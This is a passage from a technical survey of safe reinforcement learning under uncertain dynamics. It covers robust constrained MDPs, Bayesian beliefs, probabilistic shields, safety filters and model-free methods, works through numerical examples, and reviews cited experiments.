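The theorem also assumes that every policy, under its worst dynamics, has some minimum probability of visiting every state. Ma and colleagues suggest starting episodes from random states to achieve this. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real machine some runs would start in the states the constraint is meant to avoid.

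### Reward and violations under changed dynamics

Bossens and Nitanda (2025) use Lagrange multipliers to weight safety against reward in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm alternates between three updates. It improves the policy while penalising large changes from the previous one, moves the model within the uncertainty set towards the dynamics that are worst for the policy, and adjusts the multipliers. The worst dynamics are a single model, the one that minimises the sum of reward and weighted safety.

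The worst model for the combined objective need not be the worst one for safety. In the charging example, when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, the worst model for the combined objective has p = 0.25, which is the model under which the robot charges most easily. Bossens and Nitanda's theorem therefore bounds the constraint cost under the models that the algorithm chose during training, averaged over all rounds. They also assume that for every model in the set, some policy meets the constraints with a margin, and write that this implies a zero duality gap. The charging example meets that condition, because always trying to charge collects at least 0.22 units under every model, but it still has a duality gap when reward and charge have separate worst cases.

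The uncertainty set must also be small. With a discount factor of 0.9, four actions and one constraint, the formula for its radius gives about 0.00004, up to an unspecified constant.

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for a worst model with a weighted average. It adds noise of several strengths to each state, ranks the resulting value estimates from best to worst, and averages them with weights that a neural network learns. It ranks reward and cost separately, so each has its own pessimistic estimate. Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to a robust CMDP if the distributions that the weights represent include the worst model for reward and the worst model for cost. However, the network learns its weights by predicting returns, and this training does not enforce that condition.

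Ma and colleagues report their results in graphs. In a grid world that was deterministic in training and slippery in the test, RRPO took the longer, safer path to the goal, while a non-robust method took the short one. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO had much lower costs than the non-robust method when gravity was 20% stronger than in the nominal model. Bossens and Nitanda report significant improvements in penalised return, which subtracts violations from reward, on dynamics inside their uncertainty set. A policy can improve on this measure by collecting more reward while violating the constraint just as often.

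Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three existing algorithms, tested them with random changes to physical properties such as pole length and quadrotor mass, and reported reward and constraint violations separately. The table gives the average return and the share of constraint violations for one of the three, PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes violations, and for RAMU, an earlier robust method.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL | RAMU |
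|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, balancing | 87, 27% | 93, 22% | 86, 20% |
| Cart with pole, tracking | 91, 21% | 112, 22% | 79, 14% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 142, 28% | 156, 13% | 120, 17% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 203, 58% | 194, 38% | 123, 31% |

Fuz-RL reduced violations in three of the four tasks. RAMU had even fewer violations in three of them, but a lower return. Every method in the table still violated the constraints at a rate of 13% or more, which is far from a guarantee. The papers by Ma, Bossens and Wan and their colleagues use different baselines and tasks, so we cannot rank their methods from these results.

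### Where does the radius come from?

The designer has to choose the radius of the uncertainty set, and Shazman and colleagues name statistical confidence intervals and knowledge of the application as sources for it.

With data, the designer can choose a radius that has a stated probability of being large enough. The total-variation distance between the estimated and the true distribution equals the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. With S possible next states there are 2^S groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that n independent observations underestimate the probability of one group by more than ρ is at most exp(−2nρ²). Adding up these chances over all groups and over all M pairs of state and action shows that the set contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ if each pair has

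n ≥ (S·ln 2 + ln(M/δ)) / (2ρ²)

observations. For 100 states, four actions, ρ = 0.02 and 95% confidence, this is about 98,000 observations per pair, or 39 million in total. If the designer knows that only five next states are possible after each action, about 16,000 per pair are enough. For the radius of 0.0005 that the ten-step limit required, the first figure rises to 157 million. Sharper inequalities reduce these numbers.

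If the observations come from a simulator, the confidence statement applies only to the simulator's dynamics. The designer also has to observe every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, for the statement to hold.

In experiments, researchers mostly choose the size of the perturbations by hand. Wan and colleagues train with ten noise levels in equal steps of 0.1. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues train a policy for a cart with a pole under random changes in gravity with a standard deviation of 0.5, then test it with a standard deviation of 2. Their policy had a peak cost of zero in the test, while a price-based policy trained with fixed gravity exceeded its limit. But the changes follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so no finite radius covers every value of gravity that the test could have drawn. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of 17 robust algorithms, also starts from the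 observation that robustness to one type of shift does not necessarily extend to another.

A larger radius protects against more models but reduces performance. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that in a single robust Bellman step, the worst-case reward falls at most linearly as the radius grows. These losses add up over many steps. For the robot with a nominal collision probability of 0.01, a radius of 0.05 raises the ten-step risk to 46%. If every policy exceeds the limit under some model in the set, the robust CMDP has no solution, and the designer has to collect more data, accept more risk or leave the system switched off.

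### Models that cannot occur

Rectangular sets cause a further loss because they include combinations of dynamics that no real environment could have. Suppose that wind raises a robot's collision probability from 0.01 to 0.03 on each exposed step. Five of the ten steps are exposed to west wind and the other five to east wind, and the wind blows from only one direction on any given day. At worst, five steps have a probability of 0.03 and five have 0.01, so the real risk is at most 18%. In a rectangular set, the opponent chooses the wind separately for each step and can raise the probability on all ten steps in the same day, so the calculated risk is 26%. With a limit of 20%, the designer would reject the policy even though its real risk never exceeds the limit.

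Grand-Clément's notes cover several types of set that link the opponent's choices and avoid part of this loss. One of them, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", caps the number of places where the dynamics can differ from the nominal model. With a cap of five steps, the worst case for the robot is again 18%. But the cap is another assumption, and it is false if six steps can go wrong. Designers can also weight the models by how plausible they are, which requires a probability distribution over the dynamics.

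Like the other guarantees, those for robust CMDPs hold only if the true dynamics lie inside the set. In the collision example, the 26% limit holds for every collision probability up to 0.03. If the true probability is 0.031, the theorem does not imply that the risk is close to 26%, and the designer would need a separate argument to show how quickly violations grow outside the set. A 95% confidence set therefore leaves up to a 5% chance that the designer has no guarantee, and if the designer chose the radius by hand, there is no such percentage.

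## What changes if uncertainty about the dynamics is treated as a probability?

A robust policy must be safe under every model in the uncertainty set, including models that the designer considers very unlikely. The Bayesian approach replaces the set with a probability distribution over possible dynamics. The designer starts with a prior, their beliefs before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior with Bayes' rule as data arrive.

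Suppose the designer of the leaning object is 99% sure that b = 0.5 and 1% sure that b = −0.5, meaning the motor is wired backwards. The object is at 0, the wind follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a push of 0.1 moves the object to 0.05. This is exactly the position predicted by b = 0.5, and it is two standard deviations from the −0.05 predicted by b = −0.5. The observation is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if b = 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of b = 0.5 by this ratio, raising them from 99 to 1 to about 730 to 1.

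### Constraints under a belief

A policy's expected cost depends on the model of the dynamics, so assigning probabilities to models also assigns probabilities to expected costs. Suppose the budget is 10, and a policy's expected cost is 5 under models with a total probability of 90% and 30 under the others. The designer can apply the budget in several ways.

- On average over the posterior. The average is 7.5, so the policy passes.
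- On a risk measure of the posterior. A common one, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst part of the distribution. The worst 20% has an average of 17.5, so the policy fails. The worst half has an average of exactly 10, so a designer who chose that level would accept it.
- On every sampled model. The algorithm draws M models from the distribution, and the policy must meet the budget under each. Five draws include a bad model 41% of the time, and 30 draws include one 96% of the time.

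A Bayesian guarantee is a credible statement, which gives a probability under the designer's own beliefs. Ignoring the wind, a designer who gives b = 0.5 a probability of 99% will conclude that a push of −0.2 at x = 0.9 has a 99% probability of being safe. If the motor is wired backwards, that push moves the object to 1.18 every time. The theorems about confidence bands instead make coverage statements, which limit the failure probability whatever the true dynamics are, as long as they belong to the assumed class.

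The two-model argument showed that no algorithm can give a coverage statement better than 50% for both signs of b at x = 0.9. The credible statement reaches 99% because the prior gives almost no weight to one of the signs. That may be enough for a manufacturer if one motor in a hundred really leaves the factory wired backwards, since 99 machines in a hundred will then be safe. But if the 99% is a guess about a single machine, the safety probability is also a guess.

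### Can the agent get home?

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety for an exploring agent that has a probabilistic belief about the environment's dynamics. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake, which is false for a skier who enters a valley without a lift. Under this definition, the agent follows an exploration policy until a random recall time and then switches to a return policy. Exploration is safe at level 0.98, for example, if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least 0.98. This probability averages over the randomness in the environment and the belief about its dynamics.

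The same return policy has to work in all the models. If the way back is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, a return route exists in every model, but the agent doesn't know which way to go.

Planning with the average model is also not enough. Suppose a robot enters a room whose door either always opens from the inside or never does, with probability 0.5 each. The average model treats this uncertainty as a new 0.5 chance of getting out at each attempt, so in that model a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In reality, the robot gets out with probability 0.5 however often it tries, because the door is the same at each attempt.

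Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy is safe in their sense is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of returning. For a move that either always succeeds or always fails, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), where p is the believed probability that it succeeds. The door has p = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, so the bound v on the chance of getting out satisfies

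v = 0.5 + 0.5v − 0.5, hence v = 0.

The bound is valid but too pessimistic, since the true chance is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the penalty would have been enough in their terrain experiments. For the door, half the penalty gives exactly v = 0.5.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, with a prior based on satellite height measurements. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not up them. They measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, about the terrain, which was 7,680 at safety level 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover with no safety constraint reached only 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the average model did as badly.

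Unlike a rectangular uncertainty set, the belief in this method can link the dynamics of different states, so the rover can learn about a slope from a distance before it commits to driving down. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later provided a similar guarantee that the agent can return, with less computation, for deterministic environments where the agent starts in states known to be safe.

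### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Exact Bayesian calculations are infeasible for a large neural network, so deep reinforcement learning uses approximations. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that learns from camera images. Its world model is a neural network that predicts the results of each action. To approximate a posterior, LAMBDA fits a bell curve to the network weights that training passes through. It then samples several models from this distribution, simulates the policy in each, and keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. If five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 27, LAMBDA plans with 27. The optimistic reward estimate leads it to try uncertain but promising behaviour, while the pessimistic cost estimate makes it more cautious where the danger is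 uncertain.

At the end of training, LAMBDA was the only agent tested that met the cost limit in all six tasks of Safety Gym, a robot navigation benchmark. During training, it incurred costs at about the same rate as the other methods, and it may begin with random actions. As and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. Even then, the highest of a few sampled costs is not a reliable upper limit, as the example of five draws shows.

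ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims for safety during learning as well. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It first ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy would visit the states where the dynamics are most uncertain, because knowing the dynamics better lets it certify more policies as safe. It then maximises reward among the policies it can certify. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the cost budget. It assumes a Gaussian process model, a known RKHS norm bound and Gaussian noise.

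The version of ActSafe for camera images replaces the theorem's Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, and its set of plausible models contains only the members of the ensemble. The theorem requires this set to contain the true dynamics, which will hardly ever match one of a few networks exactly. Like SOOPER, the algorithm adds a penalty for disagreement between the networks to the cost of each step. The weight of this penalty is a tunable setting, so it may be too small to cover the worst model.

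Their simulations also use a method called TS1, which draws a new prediction from the model at each time step instead of following one sampled model throughout. This has the same flaw as using the average model. In the door example, TS1 would draw a new lock at each attempt, so a simulated robot would fail ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, while the real robot does so with probability 0.5. LAMBDA avoids this problem by keeping each sampled model fixed for a whole simulated run.

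In the Safety Gym experiments, ActSafe first collected data for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, without any safety requirement. Afterwards it had far fewer violations than LAMBDA but earned slightly less reward. On two small balancing tasks, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost during exploration, while a version that planned with the average model was unsafe.

### Enforcing the constraint on every sampled model

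The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues doesn't need to find the worst model, because it comes with a theorem about sampled models. As before, the designer supplies a nominal model with an error bound B, and some policy must stay below the budget by a margin Δ under every model the bound allows.

1. The algorithm draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian-process prior and keeps them for the whole of learning.
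2. After each episode, it updates the confidence band and clips any part of a sampled function that lies outside.
3. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward under the average model, subject to two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be below the budget by a smaller margin Δ_ζ under *each* of the M functions, and the policy must visit states that are uncertain enough to be informative.
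4. When no safe policy is informative enough, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest reward.

The safety proof needs only one good sample. If one of the M functions is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, the policy's cost under that function is close to its true cost. The tighter budget covers the difference, with a margin of

Δ_ζ = ζ·√d·T²·C/σ,

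where d is the number of state coordinates, T the length of an episode, C the highest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Clipping can't move the good sample further from the truth as long as the band contains the truth.

This is a coverage statement, even though the samples come from a prior, because Vignola and colleagues treat the true dynamics as fixed and use the prior only to generate candidates. They contrast this with scenario optimisation, an older method that also enforces constraints on random samples. That method guarantees that violations are rare under the distribution that produced the samples, but the guarantee does not cover a fixed system that did not come from that distribution.

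### How many samples does the theorem need?

Let φ be defined so that a random function from the prior stays within ζ of the nominal model everywhere with probability e^(−φ). If the true dynamics differ from the nominal model by a function with norm B, the chance that a sample comes close to them is smaller, but at least e^(−(B²/2 + φ)). The factor e^(−B²/2) also appears in an ordinary bell curve, whose height at B standard deviations from the centre is e^(−B²/2) times its peak. A sample has to be close in all d coordinates at once, so the exponent is multiplied by d. Requiring that all M samples miss with probability at most δ gives

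M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

For δ = 0.01, d = 1, B = 2 and φ = 3, the exponential is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 and M is about 680. With B = 4, the exponential is e⁻¹¹ and M is about 276,000. With B = 2, a pendulum needs about 101,000 samples because it has at least two state coordinates, its angle and its speed. A cart with a pole has at least four and needs about 2.2 billion.

The value φ = 3 is optimistic, because ζ must be small enough to keep the margin Δ_ζ below Δ. With 50-step episodes, a maximum cost of 1 per step, σ = 0.1 and d = 1, the margin is 25,000ζ. If Δ is 5, ζ must be below 0.0002. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, a sample falls within 0.0002 of the nominal model at a single point only about 0.016% of the time, so φ is at least 8.7. M is then more than 200,000, even with B = 2.

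Vignola and colleagues used M = 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments and M = 5 with neural networks. For B = 2, φ = 3 and one coordinate, the bound guarantees only an 18% chance that at least one of 30 samples is close to the true dynamics. They took the bound from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), which applies the same idea to predictive control, and describe it as a conservative worst case. Although the theorem does not cover this case, a small sample can also work without a close match, because a policy is safe whenever at least one sampled model predicts a cost as high as the true one.

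The main experiments on the two balancing tasks used the TS1 shortcut, which the theorem also doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues compared TS1 with the theorem's method, which keeps the same sampled functions throughout learning. Neither had any violations in five runs per task. A variant that drew new functions from the posterior in each episode had small violations in the cart-pole task.

For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues used ensembles of five networks, which they first trained on recorded data. In simulation, they repeated each experiment 25 times, and the algorithm met the constraint in every episode. They also tested it on the remote-controlled race car from the SOOPER experiments, after recording 25,000 steps with a safe but suboptimal policy. In three repetitions of 75 episodes, the car improved on its initial reward and stayed within the budget. A version that enforced the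 constraint only on the average cost estimate had higher costs during learning. They call the neural-network version an empirical heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

### When the prior is wrong

Bayes' rule weighs the models in the prior only against one another, so if none of them is right, the posterior can still concentrate more and more on a wrong one.

Suppose the designer of the leaning object considers only b = 0.5 and b = 1, with equal probability, but the true value is −0.5. The agent pushes with 0.1 from x = 0, and the object moves to −0.05 on average. The model with b = 0.5 predicts 0.05, which is closer than the 0.1 predicted by the model with b = 1. With a noise level of 0.05, each trial therefore multiplies the odds in favour of b = 0.5 by a typical factor of e^2.5 ≈ 12. After four trials, the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1. The agent now assigns almost all the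 probability to b = 0.5, so it predicts that a push of −0.5 will move the object from 0.9 to 0.83 on average, but the push will actually move it to 1.33 on average.

A designer who compared the predictions with the measurements would notice this error, but other errors don't show up in the data. Suppose b really is 0.5 for weak pushes, but the motor can never change the lean by more than 0.06 in one step. Every trial with a push of 0.1 agrees with the model, and thousands of them narrow the posterior around b = 0.5. At x = 0.9, even the strongest push leaves the object at 1.02, outside the safe interval.

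A coverage statement also depends on its assumptions. If the designer sets B = 2 and draws the 680 samples the formula requires, but the true norm is 4, the guaranteed chance of a close sample falls from 99% to about 1%.

Neural ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from their training data. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior uncertainty there, but nothing forces the members of an ensemble to disagree. Five networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar state, and a penalty based on their disagreement would then be close to zero.

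The evidence on how ensembles behave away from their training data is indirect, because the experiments count violations instead of checking the error estimates. In one test of ActSafe, a simulated robot trained for 300,000 steps to reach a goal, then continued under different dynamics, with the motor gear and floor damping changed. Versions without the disagreement penalty, or without ActSafe's optimiser for keeping policies within the limit, did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism helped, although it sometimes reduced the reward. The test covered one navigation task with five repetitions, and As and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system and how pessimistic the agent is.

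## Do shields and model-free methods remove the need for a known model?

Neither shields nor model-free methods can guarantee a safe first action without prior knowledge, because the two-model argument applies to both. The methods described so far model the whole of the dynamics, as an uncertainty set, a confidence band or a belief. A shield needs a model only of what affects safety, and it blocks or replaces actions that are too risky according to that model. A model-free method learns from experience how good each action is and never estimates the dynamics.

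### What a shield computes

Suppose a delivery robot's crash probability must be at most 10%. For each state, let β be the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve from there. At a junction, a shortcut leads to a dry corridor with β = 0.02 or an icy one with β = 0.12, each half the time. The average is 0.07, so the shield allows the shortcut. A bridge leads to a state with β = 0.15, so the shield doesn't allow the robot to always choose it. But the robot may take the bridge 37.5% of the time and the shortcut otherwise, because 0.375 × 0.15 + 0.625 × 0.07 = 0.10.

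After each move, the robot gets a new risk limit. The new limits never average more than the old one, so the probability of ever crashing stays at or below 10%. For example, if the robot takes the short cut, it could continue with a limit of 0.12 in the icy corridor and 0.08 in the dry one, which average 0.10. The limit in a state can't be lower than that state's β, so the robot always has a permitted action.

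*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves this guarantee for every policy the agent can learn behind the shield, both during and after training. The proof requires that β not underestimate the risk. Value iteration, the usual algorithm, starts from zero risk in every safe state and raises the estimates each round, so stopping early underestimates the risk. The paper therefore uses a variant that also computes an upper bound.

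Calculating β uses transition probabilities but no rewards, so the shield's model can leave out everything that affects only the reward. In the paper's version of Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. A full model would need a separate state for every combination of remaining coins. The shield's model tracks only the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost, but still has more than 100,000 states. A model-free algorithm learns to collect coins while the shield restricts its actions. In all the test environments, the shielded agent met its safety limit throughout training.

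The designer still needs the exact probabilities for the part of the environment that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this assumption "strong" and note that most shielding methods share it. If the true β of the icy corridor were 0.30, the shortcut would carry a 16% risk, and the shield would still allow it.

### Estimating the probabilities by counting

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use a four-step method that replaces the known probabilities with estimates.

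1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count how often each next state follows.
2. Turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for an unknown probability that follows exactly from the binomial distribution. For example, 10 crashes in 1,000 tries give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.
3. Collect all the transition probabilities that lie within the intervals. They form an uncertainty set like those of robust CMDPs.
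4. Compute β and the shield as before, but use the worst probabilities in the set at each step.

The soundness theorem states that if the set contains the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the safety limit in the true environment. The set contains them with at least the confidence the designer chose, such as 95%. The designer therefore sets both the crash probability the shield may allow and the probability that the shield itself is wrong.

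All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each must be wider. With 100 states and four actions, there are up to 40,000 possible transitions. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, each can have at most a one in 800,000 chance of being wrong. For 10 crashes in 1,000 tries, the upper end of the interval then rises from 1.8% to about 3.5%.

### What counting cannot rule out

Suppose the robot drives down a corridor 100 times without crashing. A robot with a 3% chance of crashing on each trip would still do this 4.8% of the time, so the trips show only that the crash probability is below about 3%, with one-sided 95% confidence. More safe trips lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

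With 40,000 intervals, 100 safe tries are consistent with a crash probability of up to 13%. After 20,000 tries, the most that the experiments used, this upper bound falls to 0.07%. But the bound applies to every action in every state, because the counts cannot rule out a direct jump to the crash state from anywhere. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case risk adds up to 51%, so the designer could not build a shield with a 10% risk limit for such a run, even if the robot never crashes in reality.

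Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need one more piece of knowledge, and they test two versions. In one, the designer knows the transition graph, which specifies the possible next states after each action but not their probabilities. In the other, the designer knows a minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for any other transition. For an action that has always led to the same next state, reaching this threshold takes about 1,400 tries with p_min = 0.01 and about 14,000 with p_min = 0.001.

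The designer can't tell from the counts whether p_min is correct. Suppose the designer assumes a p_min of 0.01, but the corridor's true crash probability is 0.0001. The robot has an 87% chance of not crashing in 1,400 tries, and if it doesn't crash, the shield will treat a crash as impossible. A robot that then uses the corridor 1,000 times has an almost 10% chance of crashing at least once.

In experiments on six environments, the robust shields met their safety thresholds. Shields built from the best single estimate of each probability often earned high rewards but often failed to meet the thresholds with small or moderate amounts of data. With too few samples, the robust method could not construct a shield in some environments. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and 15 safe episodes are compatible with a violation probability of up to 18%. The experiments are therefore better evidence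 that the single-estimate shields fail than that the robust shields reach their thresholds.

The theorem applies only once the data are complete, and if they come from a simulator, it covers only the simulator's dynamics.

### Updating the shield while the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must collect its data in the real environment. The paper assumes that the designer knows the transition graph and that the environment does not change. The agent starts every episode from the same state and cannot jump to a state of its choice, as it could in a simulator. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm re-estimates the transition probabilities and recomputes the shield.

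The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Before there are any data, every action looks unsafe, so the shield relies mostly on this fallback. The agent also ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5% of steps, which almost certainly happens at least once in 100 steps.

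Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield because a cautious shield can block the exploration that would show an action to be safe. When they restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. They consider some violations during learning unavoidable and try to keep them few, so their method doesn't guarantee safety. They compare three ways of estimating probabilities. Only one provides a confidence statement from finite data, and it sometimes needed more data than the agent collected.

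Each experiment was repeated 100 times. With the default settings, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, in 3.6% to 4.5% in three other tasks, and never in the fifth. Without a shield, the figure was 40.1% in one task and 99.2% in another. The shield prevented most unsafe episodes in these two tasks, but its 95% threshold did not limit the risk of a whole episode to 5%. The shield does not account for risks already taken, so several acceptable risks can add up.

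Cautious estimates did not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft task, the agent soon found a mediocre route. Data from this route narrowed the intervals there, so the route looked safer than others the agent had hardly tried, and the shield then forced the agent to stay on it.

The planning horizon also mattered. In the task where the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

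### Zero violation in total

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q, an algorithm that uses neither a model nor a simulator, and proves that it has zero constraint violation if the number of episodes is large enough. Triple-Q assumes that some policy meets the constraint with a margin, but the agent need not know this policy.

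Their measure of violation is a total over all episodes in which safer episodes offset unsafe ones, as in the results of Liu and colleagues. The algorithm deliberately aims for slightly more safety than the constraint requires, so that the surplus from later episodes makes up for the deficit from early ones.

Triple-Q chooses the action with the highest value of

(estimated reward) + (Z/η) · (estimated safety),

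where η is a constant and Z is a running estimate of the violation so far. Z starts at zero, and the algorithm first updates it after about K^0.6 episodes. With a million episodes, the agent therefore ignores safety for about the first 4,000. If these exceed a cost budget by 5 units each, the remaining 996,000 episodes only have to stay 0.02 units below the budget on average for the total to be zero.

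The theorem also requires an extremely large K, about 10⁵⁰ episodes for a problem with five states, two actions, five steps per episode and a safety margin of 1. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, but the theorem provides no guarantee for shorter runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026), an overview of the field by Triple-Q's first author, describes Triple-Q's learning as "violation-free", which is true of the total violation but not of each episode.

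Cancellation also happens in practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) tested standard algorithms on a small random CMDP. These algorithms have good guarantees for the total, but their errors could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes when counted without cancellation. A modified algorithm avoided this. According to *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), an earlier algorithm limited the violation without cancellation to about T^0.93 over T episodes, which is 380,000 for a million episodes, up to constants. The paper aims to reduce this to √T, or 1,000.

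Triple-Q can work without a model because its guarantee doesn't cover any particular episode. The guarantee could suit a delivery company that has to meet an average emissions limit over many trips.

### Learning behind a perfect filter

A model-free learner can also train behind a safety filter, which checks each action and replaces any that would lead to danger. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study systems that must never fail. They assume that every episode starts in a safe state, that the dynamics do not change, and that a perfect filter exists. A perfect filter changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever.

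Under its assumptions, their theorem establishes three results. The system stays safe whatever the learner proposes. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges behind the filter. The best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best policy that never fails, because the filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the learner can still reproduce any safe policy, and it makes everything else the learner tries safe.

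Building a perfect filter requires knowing the dynamics. For the leaning object at x = 0.9, the filter's threshold of −0.16 is correct only if b = 0.5. If the true b is 0.25, the filter replaces a push of 0 with −0.16, which moves the object to 1.04, outside the safe interval. The learner doesn't need to know b, but a filter built with the wrong b can't guarantee safety for any learner.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a car that had to avoid walls and obstacles. One filter used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two learning methods that had no filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car then came to a safe stop. This filter had no violations in either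 task over five repetitions, and the car earned at least as much reward as it did with the unfiltered methods. But the filter uses a model at every step, even though the learner is model-free, and its simulated trajectories have to match the car's real ones.

### Learning the filter from data

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) learn the filter as well. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data from the environment and a definition of failure, such as a pole tilting too far, and then repeats three steps.

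1. Train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state, and treat the model as reliable only where its predictions are certain enough.
2. Train a filter inside this model. The filter gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the system is safe and the model reliable, and a large penalty when either condition fails. A further term discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.
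3. Train the control policy behind the filter, partly in the real environment, and add the new data to the old.

More data extend the region where the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive. In a task where a cart must reach a goal while balancing a pole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure during training. In that task and a harder one with a two-legged walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, including one designed to limit violations. It also matched or exceeded the reward of the other safe learning methods. The results are averages over ten repetitions, all in simulation, and exclude any failures during initial data collection.

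Dyna-SAuR does not need a known model, but it does not guarantee safety. Eisele and colleagues describe its learned filter as an approximation of a rigorous one. The learned filter works only if the ensemble can detect where its predictions are unreliable, and ensembles can fail to do this far from their training data. The walking robot's performance also levelled off, which Eisele and colleagues link to the difficulty of extending the reliable region in a system with many state variables.

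### Where each method puts the assumption

| Method | What it takes as given | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with known probabilities | Exact safety-relevant dynamics | A limit on the risk of the whole run, during and after training |
| Robust shield | A simulator with the true probabilities, and either the transition graph or p_min | The same limit, with a chosen confidence, once sampling is complete |
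| Adaptive shield | The transition graph and unchanging dynamics | No proven limit on violations |
| Triple-Q | A strictly safe policy exists, and the agent can continue after violations | Zero violation in total over a very large number of episodes |
| Learning behind a perfect filter | The perfect filter, and a safe starting state | No failure at any step |
| Dyna-SAuR | Initial data, a definition of failure, and an ensemble that recognises its own errors | No proven limit on failures |

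## How much safety survives when the model is wrong?

A guarantee no longer applies when the true dynamics lie outside the assumed set, but the extra risk may still be small. The robot in the discussion of uncertainty sets had a worst-case collision probability of 0.03 per step, which gives a risk of 26.3% over ten steps. If the true probability is 0.031, the risk is 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or 27.0%. General bounds on the extra risk from model error are useful for small errors and short runs, but for long runs they often allow almost any outcome.

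### From an error per step to an error in total cost

The basic result, the simulation lemma, compares the expected discounted cost of one policy under the assumed dynamics P̂ and the true dynamics P. Suppose that in every state the two distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, so that moving at most ε of the probability turns one into the other. Each step costs between 0 and C, and γ is the discount factor.

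Let V̂(s) and V(s) be the expected discounted costs from state s under P̂ and P. Each equals the immediate cost plus γ times the average cost from the next state. The immediate costs cancel in the difference:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·(E_P[V̂] − E_P̂[V̂]) + γ·E_P[V − V̂]

Here E_P and E_P̂ are averages over the next state. The first term averages the same function, V̂, under two distributions. Since V̂ is never below 0 or above C/(1 − γ), moving a probability of ε changes its average by at most εC/(1 − γ). The second term is the same difference one step later, so the errors form a geometric series:

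|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεC/(1 − γ)²

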